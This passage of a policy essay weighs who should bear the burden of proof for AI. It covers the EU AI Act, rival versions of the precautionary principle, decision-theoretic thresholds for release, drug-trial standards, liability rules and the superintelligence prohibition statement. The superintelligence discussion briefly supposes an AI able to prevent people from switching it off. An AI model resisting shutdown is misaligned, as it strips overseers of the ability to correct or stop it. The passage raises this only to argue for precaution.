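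They called the draft AI Act a "timid" version of their idea because it covered too few systems, did not require proof of fairness, and kept the provider's documentation confidential. They did not mention that it also let most providers assess themselves. The article describes conformity assessment as the work of specific assessment bodies, but in the final law this is true of only a minority of the uses on Annex III. Their own proposal is unclear about which systems it covers. The conclusion limits the presumption to high-risk AI, but elsewhere they want to require justification for all AI systems before sale, which would include spam filters.

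### Cost, delay and paper compliance

Malgieri and Pasquale do not estimate what licensing would cost, and they admit that it "may not seem administrable now". They would charge fees to fund the regulator and begin with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people. This protects small firms, but they point out that a start-up that scores students can do serious harm with few customers. They therefore propose giving small firms lighter duties instead of exemptions, which would save less than exempting them.

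The EU's experience suggests that the cost objection is serious. Even with self-assessment, lawmakers found the burden "heavier than expected" before the main duties had begun, and in the Omnibus they gave smaller companies simpler forms. Defenders of the act reply that rules also help companies. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue that regulation brings legal certainty and customer trust. They cite aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million as oversight grew stricter. Aircraft and pilot training also improved over those decades, so the figures don't isolate the effect of regulation, but aviation does show that an industry can grow enormously under strict rules.

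If the authority isn't ready to approve products, either the products are delayed or the government postpones the rule, as the EU did in 2026. Other countries would struggle too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in institutions. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment. Licensing every hiring and benefits tool would require many of the same skills and probably far more staff.

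Paper compliance means producing the right documents without making the system any safer. Human oversight is easy to fake, because a provider can write that a clerk reviews every result even if the clerk has only ten seconds for each. Eguiluz and colleagues, who support the act, warn that overseers without training or authority can be worse than none, since they lend a bad system false legitimacy. Outside review and publication would each catch some of this. Malgieri and Pasquale want providers to publish at least a summary of their justification so that the people affected can contest it. They also want audits and licence renewals, because a company can meet a standard when it applies for a licence and abandon it later.

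Their proposal also sets no standard of proof. A provider would have to show that its system is "not discriminatory" and "not unfair", and a cautious official could always ask for a test on one more group of people. Two countries could therefore adopt the same presumption of unlawfulness and end up with very different amounts of AI in use.

The table compares the regimes on the four features of any AI rule.

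| Regime | If nobody acts | Who must give reasons | How strong the reasons must be | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Stays off | Nobody can apply | – | Authorities and courts, after a breach |
| EU high-risk uses on Annex III, except biometrics (from December 2027) | Stays off | Provider | Enough to meet the act's requirements, which following the standards presumes | Provider before sale, authorities afterwards |
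| EU biometrics (from December 2027) | Stays off | Provider | Same | Notified body or public regulator, or in some cases the provider |
| EU exemption under Article 6(3) | Counts as high-risk | Provider | Enough to show no significant risk of harm | Provider before sale, authorities on request |
| Chinese filing | Stays off | Company | Enough to satisfy the regulator | Cyberspace Administration |
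| Canadian directive | Stays off | Department | Rises with the impact level | Department, or the Treasury Board at the top level |
| New York City and Los Angeles schools | Stays off | Whoever wants the ban lifted | Not specified | School district |
| Malgieri and Pasquale's licence | Stays off | Provider | Not specified | Licensing authority |

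## Does the precautionary principle put the burden on those who want to use AI?

People who want AI to require approval before use often appeal to the precautionary principle, which grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Opponents say it treats every invention as guilty until proven innocent. Kaivanto (2025) reports in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that the principle has more than twenty definitions, and only some of them fit that description.

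### What the versions require

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection of the environment. Principle 15 doesn't specify who must prove the danger, and a government can still refuse to act because the remedy would cost too much. If we extend it to the benefits office, the head of the claims team could not dismiss a serious worry just because nobody has proved that the chatbot loses urgent claims. The objectors would still need to explain why the threat is serious and why their remedy is worth its cost.

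In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment. The threat doesn't have to be serious or irreversible. The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Someone must still point to a threat first, so a court could read the statement as splitting the burdens, as some American states do for self-defence. Objectors would have to produce some evidence of danger, and the proponent would then have to persuade the court.

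The Wingspread group set no standard of proof. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, proposed an extreme one in testimony to the US Senate in 2002, saying that risky activities should stay forbidden until evidence "shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that this literally means 100% certainty, which is more than criminal courts require. Nobody could prove with certainty that either the chatbot or the clerks will do no damage.

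The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more moderate. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harm and evaluated the science as fully as they can. They must keep their measures proportionate and compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. The measures are provisional but have no fixed end date, lasting as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high. Officials may not use tight budgets to excuse long delays in finding out more.

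The Commission rejected any general reversal of the burden of proof. Lawmakers had already reversed it for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which count as hazardous until a business shows otherwise. For other products, the Commission would decide case by case. The AI Act fits this pattern. Providers of hiring tools will carry the burden because lawmakers put hiring on a list, while the maker of a spam filter has no such burden. According to the European Parliament's research service, most experts agree that the principle does not itself call for bans or a reversed burden (EPRS, 2015).

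| Version | What triggers it | Who bears the burden of proof | Limits on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Not stated | Must be cost-effective |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Threat of harm to health or the environment | Proponent | Must follow a look at all alternatives |
| European Commission, 2000 | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Decided case by case | Proportionate, provisional and open to review |
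| Blackwelder, 2002 | Risk of significant damage, with scientific uncertainty | Proponent, who must show that no damage will occur | None stated |

### When every option carries a risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version fails because it forbids every option. If a threat of harm is enough to stop an activity, the benefits office cannot run the chatbot, because it could leave an urgent claim at the back of the queue. But the office cannot keep relying on its clerks either, because their backlog already makes people wait for rent money. A nationwide ban on such chatbots would prolong those waits, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice new or vivid risks and overlook familiar ones.

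Even a successful precaution can do harm. Kaivanto gives the example of CFCs, refrigerants that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests. Others cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The substitutes also warm the climate. The phase-out may well have been right, but nobody could know that by studying the dangers of CFCs alone.

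This objection has little force against the Rio and Commission versions, because a government that must choose cost-effective or proportionate measures already has to consider the possible effects of its precautions. It is a serious problem for the Wingspread and Blackwelder versions, and two philosophers have tried to repair the strong principle.

Stephen Gardiner's "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) restricts the principle to cases that meet three conditions. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and the other options carry a realistic risk of an outcome that nobody could accept. In such cases, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The chatbot doesn't meet the first two conditions, because a trial can estimate its error rate and claimants care a lot about getting paid a week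 sooner. Gardiner's version avoids Sunstein's objection because it doesn't apply to most uses of AI.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), requires a precaution to pass the same test as the activity it restricts. Suppose a claimants' group wants to ban a claims chatbot because there is some chance that it will delay urgent claims. There is also some chance that a ban will delay them, so at that level of evidence the ban fails too. If the test required stronger evidence, such as a trial in which the chatbot delayed more urgent claims than the clerks did, the chatbot could fail and the ban could pass. Steel's requirement therefore also puts a burden on people who want a ban, who must compare the AI with whatever would replace it. It can't settle a case in which the evidence of harm is equally good on both sides.

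### Permissionless innovation

The opposing doctrine is permissionless innovation, under which people may try new technologies by default and others deal with problems as they appear. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer. R Street's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* and Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) both say policymakers must choose between this doctrine and the precautionary principle. Thierer describes almost all versions of the precautionary principle as "guilty until proven innocent", but that description is wrong for the Rio version.

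Thierer first argues, as do people who want public offices to use AI by default, that the benefits lost by refusing are hard to see. This is a good reason to count those benefits, but not to assume that they are larger than the harms.

A stronger argument is that engineers discover many faults only when people use a system, so a rule that tries to prevent every fault in advance will miss some. An approver who had never seen the benefits chatbot at work might test it on hundreds of well-written claims and never think to include claims in poor English. Thierer adds that old rules rarely change, citing a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. Some of those regulations may not have needed updating. But learning from use requires someone to look for the faults and tell the designers. An office can learn much of the same by piloting the chatbot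 while clerks check its work, without leaving claimants to discover the errors.

Thierer also argues that existing law can deal with most harms after they happen. Courts can award damages, and regulators can recall products or enforce consumer protection law. This works reasonably well when one person suffers a large loss, knows what caused it and can sue whoever is responsible.

Lawsuits work badly when the harm is spread widely. If the chatbot delays 5,000 people by a week each, the total harm is large, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over one week. Anyone who does sue may struggle to show why the chatbot put them in a particular queue. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, argues that lawmakers don't have to choose between safety and innovation, and proposes narrow duties to document AI systems and make clear who is accountable for them. Such duties would make Thierer's argument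 more convincing, because lawsuits and recalls depend on records.

Delayed harms are even harder to prevent. The European Commission pointed out that if an effect takes ten or twenty years to appear, people can reduce it only at the time of exposure, before anyone can prove the cause. If a harm is irreversible, a court can at most compensate the victims. Formal models of decisions under uncertainty give extra weight to such harms for this reason.

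Thierer accepts part of this reply. He allows the most extreme precautions when harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", or directly threaten life. He thinks that autonomous weapons meet this test and that some police profiling may. In other cases, he says critics must prove the risk with a cost-benefit analysis. His rule is therefore a rebuttable presumption, and the scope of the exception depends on how we read his list. The exception leaves out unlikely disasters if a harm must be both probable and catastrophic, but it covers much of what supporters of precaution worry about if either is enough.

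European industry has promoted a related idea, the innovation principle, since 2013. Under its original wording, EU institutions should fully assess and address any proposed rule's effect on innovation. Some critics suspect that companies want to use it to neutralise the precautionary principle. On a mild reading, officials only have to count lost innovation as a drawback of a rule. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, went much further in 2019, arguing that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this position a mirror image of Blackwelder's version.

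### Can an office follow both principles?

Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Both ask officials to count the costs of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal, and to act without waiting for certainty when one cost is much larger than the other. The model comes from signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a warning sign must be before someone acts on it. It depends on a ratio:

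*R* = (probability that the system is harmless × cost of wrongful refusal) ÷ (probability that it is harmful × cost of wrongful approval)

When *R* is very small, officials should restrict the system immediately, as the precautionary principle recommends. When *R* is very large, they should allow it immediately, as the innovation principle recommends. In between, they should wait, monitor the system and decide based on the evidence.

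How small or large *R* must be for officials to decide without waiting for a test result depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose a test can pick the harmful system out of a pair only 56% of the time. Under the formulas, with the tolerance that Kaivanto uses for illustration, officials should restrict when *R* is below about 0.57, permit when it is above about 1.75, and wait for the result in between. If the test is right 76% of the time, the limits are about 1/23 and 23, so officials should nearly always wait. If the test is no better than a coin toss, they have no reason to wait, and should restrict when *R* is below 1 and permit when it is above 1.

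Say there is a 20% chance that the benefits chatbot is unfit, that running an unfit chatbot for a year would do $400,000 of harm, and that refusing a fit one would cost claimants $50,000. *R* is then (0.8 × $50,000) ÷ (0.2 × $400,000), or 0.5. If the office has only the vendor's demonstration, which is about as informative as the 56% test, the chatbot should stay off. If the office can run a trial that is right 76% of the time, it should run the trial and act on the result. This seems sensible, and it shows that better evidence can make a presumption less important.

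Kaivanto also uses the model to defend regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product for a limited time under supervision. Limiting the scale of a test is meant to keep *R* in the middle range. Scale alone wouldn't do this for the chatbot, because running it on a tenth of the claims divides both costs by ten and leaves *R* at 0.5. But supervision could raise *R*. If clerks recheck the ordinary queue every evening, they might reduce the harm from an unfit chatbot to $80,000 and the gain from a fit one to $20,000. *R* would then be 1, and the office could monitor the chatbot in use.

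The two principles agree here because Kaivanto uses them as names for two results of the same calculation. Kaivanto admits that interest groups will fight over the numbers that go into it. If the claims team values earlier payments at $200,000 instead of $50,000, *R* rises to 2, and the office should switch the chatbot on with no evidence beyond the demonstration. Neither weak principle settles who loses if people can't agree on the numbers, so the office still needs a rule about the burden of persuasion. Kaivanto also concludes that the calculation doesn't work for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses and what each mistake would cost.

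### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a much stronger presumption in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. One of them, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell is right only if the conditions could be met. If they couldn't, the signatories would be asking for a permanent ban and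 should defend it as one.

Superintelligence is a better candidate for Gardiner's principle than the chatbot. Nobody has reliable probabilities for it, and the threatened outcomes include human extinction. The disputed condition is that people care little about the gains they would give up. Another signatory, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because controllable AI tools could deliver the benefits. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases that those tools can't would disagree, so Gardiner's conditions don't hold for that person.

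The scientific condition could be met in principle, though perhaps not for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that such a prohibition might be lifted if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed that their methods work for superintelligence. But they also expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, success with weaker systems is poor evidence about superintelligence, and a careful scientist could withhold agreement indefinitely. Consensus would require a convincing explanation of why methods that work on weaker systems will keep working on stronger ones.

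The word "will" makes the condition more demanding than the one in a later declaration, on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, which asks for consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely. Scientists can judge whether a safe method exists, but whether a particular company will follow it while racing its rivals depends on laws and inspections, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of those.

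Public buy-in may be easier to get. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, so some of them might accept it once scientists agreed. But the signatories set no threshold and don't explain whose consent counts, although superintelligence would affect every country. Poll results are also easy to overstate. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll had found that 5% support the unregulated status quo. The other 95% could include people who have no opinion or who only want ordinary regulation.

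Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, objects to a prohibition that lasts "until proven safe". According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball doesn't see how existing research could continue under it and fears that enforcing it would take a global body with almost unchecked power. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Ball thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, but told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Waiting to react is reasonable for the benefits chatbot, which an office can switch off, but much harder to defend for a system that might be able to prevent people from switching it off.

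Ball's worry about enforcement still matters, because under Steel's requirement the prohibition has to pass the same test as the technology. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They argue that the current race is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is the right kind of comparison, but it relies on their guesses about how both would turn out.

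The statement also doesn't specify who decides when its conditions are met. In a debate with Ball that Liron Shapira published, Tegmark suggested that companies should demonstrate safety to an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US regulator of food and drugs. An agency can make a decision and give reasons, which a company or the public can challenge. Under the statement as written, a developer with excellent evidence would have nowhere to submit it, and the prohibition could continue only because nobody had the authority to lift it.

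## When is it better to wait, and who should have to find out?

An agency with the power to approve AI systems would have to decide how sure it must be before approving one. Let *p* be the probability that a system is safe. Releasing it brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and causes a loss *L* if it is harmful, both compared with carrying on as before. On average, release is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when

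*p* > *L* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is a standard of proof. It comes from the same comparison as Kaivanto's ratio *R*, since release is worthwhile whenever *R* is above 1. If the benefit and the loss are equal, the standard is 50%, as in an ordinary civil case. A standard of 95%, which is about what criminal courts require, is justified only if the loss would be 19 times the benefit.

### A worked example

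Suppose a company has built a system that tells patients how much of their medicine to take. The system has an 80% chance of being safe. It would bring $10 million of benefit if it is safe and do $90 million of harm if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) The threshold for release is 90 ÷ (10 + 90), or 90%, so an 80% chance is not enough. The expected value of releasing the system is $8 million − $18 million, or −$10 million.

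Now suppose the company can run a test for $1 million that passes every safe system and catches 80% of harmful ones. If it releases the system only after a pass, the expected benefit is still $8 million. The chance that the system is harmful and passes anyway is 20% of 20%, or 4%, so the expected loss is $3.6 million. After subtracting the cost of the test, the expected value is $3.4 million, so testing first is better than either releasing the system at once or giving it up.

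A second company has a system that suggests recipes. The probability and the benefit are the same, but a bad version would do only $5 million of harm, so the threshold falls to one third. The test would prevent $0.8 million of expected harm and would cost more than that, so the company should release the system without the test.

| Value in $ millions | Dosing system (*L* = 90) | Recipe system (*L* = 5) |
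|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | −10 | 7 |
| Test first | 3.4 | 6.8 |

With these figures, testing is the best choice for any loss between $6.25 million and $175 million. Above that, even a system that has passed is too risky to justify the cost of the test, and the company needs a better test or a different product. The value of testing also depends heavily on the test's accuracy. Testing the dosing system would be worth −$0.2 million if the test caught only 60% of harmful systems, and $1 million if it caught 80% but also failed 30% of safe ones.

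In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) points out that doubling both the benefit and the loss leaves the threshold unchanged. High stakes on both sides therefore don't call for a stricter standard, although people often argue that high stakes do. Evidence does become more valuable, because the same $1 million test now protects twice as much. Kaplow thinks courts use the 50% standard largely because it is an obvious number to settle on, and compares it with medicine. No sensible doctor would operate on everyone who is more likely than not to be ill without asking how much the operation helps the sick and harms the healthy.

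The formula adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, so saving a million people a dollar each can outweigh ruining one person. It also treats *p* as known. An agency and a company that accept the same threshold can still disagree about release if they disagree about *p*, so it matters who has to produce the evidence.

### The value of keeping options open

The formula compares releasing a system now with never releasing it, but an agency can also wait. Suppose the dosing system would do $30 million of harm if it is unsafe. The threshold is then 75%, and the formula favours release, which is worth $2 million. But suppose hospitals abroad are already trying similar systems and will know for certain in a year whether they are safe. If a year's delay costs a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth 80% of $9 million, or $7.2 million. Economists call the advantage of leaving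 a decision open "option value".

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that release is hard to undo. If the company could withdraw a harmful system after only $3 million of damage, releasing now would be worth $7.4 million, slightly more than waiting. The second is that the agency learns something during the wait. If no hospital is trying such a system, the agency will know no more next year than it does today, and patients will have lost a year's benefit.

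Refusal can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who takes a fatal dose while the agency waits for better evidence doesn't benefit from later approval, and delays in drug regulation have caused harm of this kind. Option value therefore supports waiting only when waiting keeps more options open than acting does.

### Slow adoption of a fast technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this choice for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but one seems less likely with each year that passes without it.

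In their model, a sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck after a disaster

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years (a rate of 5% a year) and a 50% chance of being stuck. The product of the three is 0.5% a year, so a sector should switch at the start only if its yearly gain is more than 0.5% of what it would lose by being stuck. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%, so more and more sectors should switch.

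The best adoption path starts slowly and then speeds up. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, it takes almost 60, even though a better technology would seem worth adopting sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes getting stuck with it more harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a few years' delay at the start makes little difference.

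Changing the assumptions can reverse or weaken these results. If the damage is smaller than what the sector produces with the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster. If rules or other safeguards can prevent misuse, quick adoption may be best. The calculation also works only if the technology's growth rate is below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example. Above that, the benefits become infinite and the calculation no longer yields an answer.

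The most doubtful assumption for AI is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Thierer would disagree, since he thinks engineers find many faults only through use. If he is right, adopting AI early in a few sectors has the extra benefit of producing information for the rest. Acemoglu and Lensman accept this and leave it for later research. Their figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and a government can't use them to decide how long to wait. For instance, Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

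They also show why companies left to themselves will usually adopt AI too fast. A company counts the damage it would suffer itself and ignores part of the damage to everyone else. Adoption may also happen first in the wrong sectors. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for a social media platform. A tax on AI use at the same rate in every sector would therefore slow adoption without correcting which sectors adopt first.

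They propose banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting companies choose freely elsewhere. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though Kaivanto uses that term for a supervised trial. They prove that some version of this policy does better than no regulation whenever companies bear less than the full damage. But the regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, and a badly chosen list could do worse than no regulation. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who knows even less and can't predict how a developer will learn about its own technology. For such a regulator, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on how much the developer may experiment.

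### How strict drug trials should be

Nobody has reliable figures for the benefits and losses of most AI systems. Medical statistics are much better. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used them in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* to work out how strict drug trials should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. By convention, an ineffective drug may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck, whatever disease it treats. Isakov and colleagues found that this limit should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

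An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method. They measure the harm of wrongly refusing a drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They set the harm of wrongly approving a drug at 0.07 for every disease, the average severity of harm from medical treatment. They assume that a drug has a 50% chance of working before its trial, and count the harm to patients who take a useless drug in the trial or wait longer for a good one. In this version, the limit comes out looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer.

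We can put their costs into the threshold formula, with the severity of the disease as *B* and the harm from treatment as *L*. A regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer once the chance that it works passes 0.07 ÷ 0.78, or about 9%. For prostate cancer, the figure is about 58%. (These percentages differ from the trial limits, which give the chance that a useless drug will pass.)

The 9% threshold for pancreatic cancer is probably too low. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the full severity of the disease as the loss from refusing an effective drug, as though the drug would have cured everyone. If it would remove only a tenth of the burden, the loss from refusing it drops to 0.071 and the threshold rises to about 50%. The direction of their result is more convincing than its size. Patients who will soon die without treatment have less to lose from a useless drug, so a single limit for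 all diseases can't be right.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, has begun to allow for this. Its draft guidance from January 2026 describes trials whose success criteria are chosen to minimise the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and refusing effective ones. The draft isn't binding, and the usual limit on the false positive rate remains 2.5%. An AI regulator could borrow the method, but someone would first have to measure the harm done by a bad hiring tool or dosing system. Until then, the regulator can at least avoid holding a dosing system and a recipe system to the same standard.

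### Who should run the tests

For most AI systems, Hay and Spier's cost rule puts the burden on the developer, because the developer has the model, the training data and the engineers who know where the model fails. An objector may have only the public version and a list of complaints.

A developer that can test cheaply may still have no reason to. If the maker of the dosing system that would do $90 million of harm is a start-up with $5 million in assets, it can lose only that $5 million when patients sue. Even if it keeps the whole benefit of a safe system, its calculation is the same as for the recipe system, and it does better by releasing at once than by testing first. That choice is rational for the start-up, but it leaves everyone taken together $10 million worse off on average.

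Requiring the start-up to test would solve that problem but might create another, because developers rarely keep the whole benefit of what they make. If the start-up would earn only $1 million from a safe system, its expected earnings are $0.8 million, so it will drop the product rather than pay $1 million for a test. Society then loses a system that was worth testing. A strict duty to test also tends to favour large companies with many products, which could absorb the cost.

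Exempting small firms is a poor answer, because the firms that can least afford a test are often those that can least afford to compensate their victims. It would be better to require the test without making the firm pay for it. A government could pay an outside laboratory to test the start-up's system and require the start-up to hand it over, since the test is worth $3.4 million to the public even though the start-up can't recover the cost. Using an outside laboratory would also reduce the temptation to run several tests and report only the best result.

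Developers can't gather some of the evidence themselves. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that rules for large language models should address specific applications, because general risk rules are a poor fit for these models. If so, much of the burden shifts to whoever chooses the application, such as the benefits office, although the developer can tell them which faults to look for.

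### Lawsuits or rules in advance

A government can make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much testing that justifies, or it can order them to test. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

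The first consideration favours lawsuits for AI, because developers usually know more than regulators about their own systems. If a well-funded company made the dosing system, even a small risk of paying for the harm would make it test, and a regulator wouldn't have to know anything about dosing. The test becomes worthwhile once the company expects to pay $6.25 million if the system proves harmful, equivalent to about a 7% chance of paying for all $90 million of harm.

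Shavell's second and third considerations favour rules. The start-up can't pay for the harm, and victims who can't tell that software caused their injury won't sue. The cost of running each system could favour either rules or liability. Courts deal only with products that have hurt someone, while an approval agency must also examine the safe ones. But a trial about how a neural network caused an injury can easily cost more than testing it beforehand would have.

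In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. For AI, a regulator could require a basic test that even a poor developer must run, and courts could give richer developers a reason to go beyond it. This combination works badly if passing the test protects a developer from lawsuits, because the developer then has no reason to look for risks the regulator missed.

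Courts and approval agencies can use different standards of proof. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that rules on liability and rules on prohibition can both be written as a minimum strength of evidence, but the right minimum depends on different things for each. An agency deciding whether to approve the dosing system, much like Kaplow's doctor, can weigh the likely results of approving or refusing it. A court hears the case after the patients have been hurt, so its standard matters mainly because it changes what other developers do.

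A low standard of proof in court deters more developers from releasing harmful systems. But some makers of safe systems will also lose lawsuits, and others will abandon good products to avoid that risk, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best standard depends on how much deterrence and chilling it causes, and it could be above or below 50%. There is some evidence that chilling can be large. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Some of the abandoned ideas may have been dangerous, so fewer patents need not mean fewer good implants, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

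### Presumptions of defect and causation in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product liability law, takes a middle course on the burden of proof. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But lawmakers added several presumptions to help, because manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person", as the National Law Review quotes the text.

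If a patient shows enough to make a claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the patient has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

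Another presumption, the most important for AI, applies when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The patient then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court must presume the defect or link. According to DataGuidance, patients don't have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. Companies may rebut all these presumptions.

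This arrangement addresses the objector's lack of access better than simply reversing the burden would. The patient must first produce some evidence, so a company doesn't have to defend itself against every complaint. After that, hiding a bad test is riskier for the company than it used to be, since withholding it counts against the company. A company that never ran a test has nothing to disclose, but it also has little evidence to rebut a presumption. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is harder than proving that it didn't look.

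Small firms get limited relief. A larger manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component can agree not to pass the cost of a lawsuit on to that firm, but the injured person can still sue either of them. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

Countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, and CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) warns that its reach depends on how they do so and how judges apply it. The articles do not define "likely". If judges read it as "more likely than not", the presumptions will help patients much less in countries where that is already the ordinary standard of proof than in countries that normally require a higher one.

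The directive also leaves out many of the harms that AI causes. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Someone who loses a job offer to a biased hiring tool has usually suffered none of these. The European Commission had proposed a separate *EU AI Liability Directive* for lawsuits in which victims must prove fault, arguing that some AI systems are so opaque and complex that this could be impossible. It later withdrew the proposal, so those victims must rely on national rules. If the benefits chatbot puts an urgent claim in the wrong queue and the claimant falls behind on the rent, the new directive gives the claimant no right to compensation or to see the chatbot's test results.

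## What happened when drug makers had to prove their case?

Between 1906 and 1962, American law moved the burden of justification for new medicines from the government to the companies that sell them. Economists and doctors have argued about the results ever since, so drugs are one of the best-studied cases of an approval-first rule.

### The laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962

Clark Stanley sold "snake oil" at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago without having to prove anything about it. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 set rules for labels, but companies could still sell a medicine without testing it first. A government chemistry bureau had to find the frauds. In 1916 the bureau tested Stanley's liniment and found it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley was fined $20, according to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

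In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than 100 people, many of them children. Basic safety tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required them. Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies submit new drugs to the FDA before selling them. If the agency didn't object within a set period, the drug was deemed approved and the company could start selling it.

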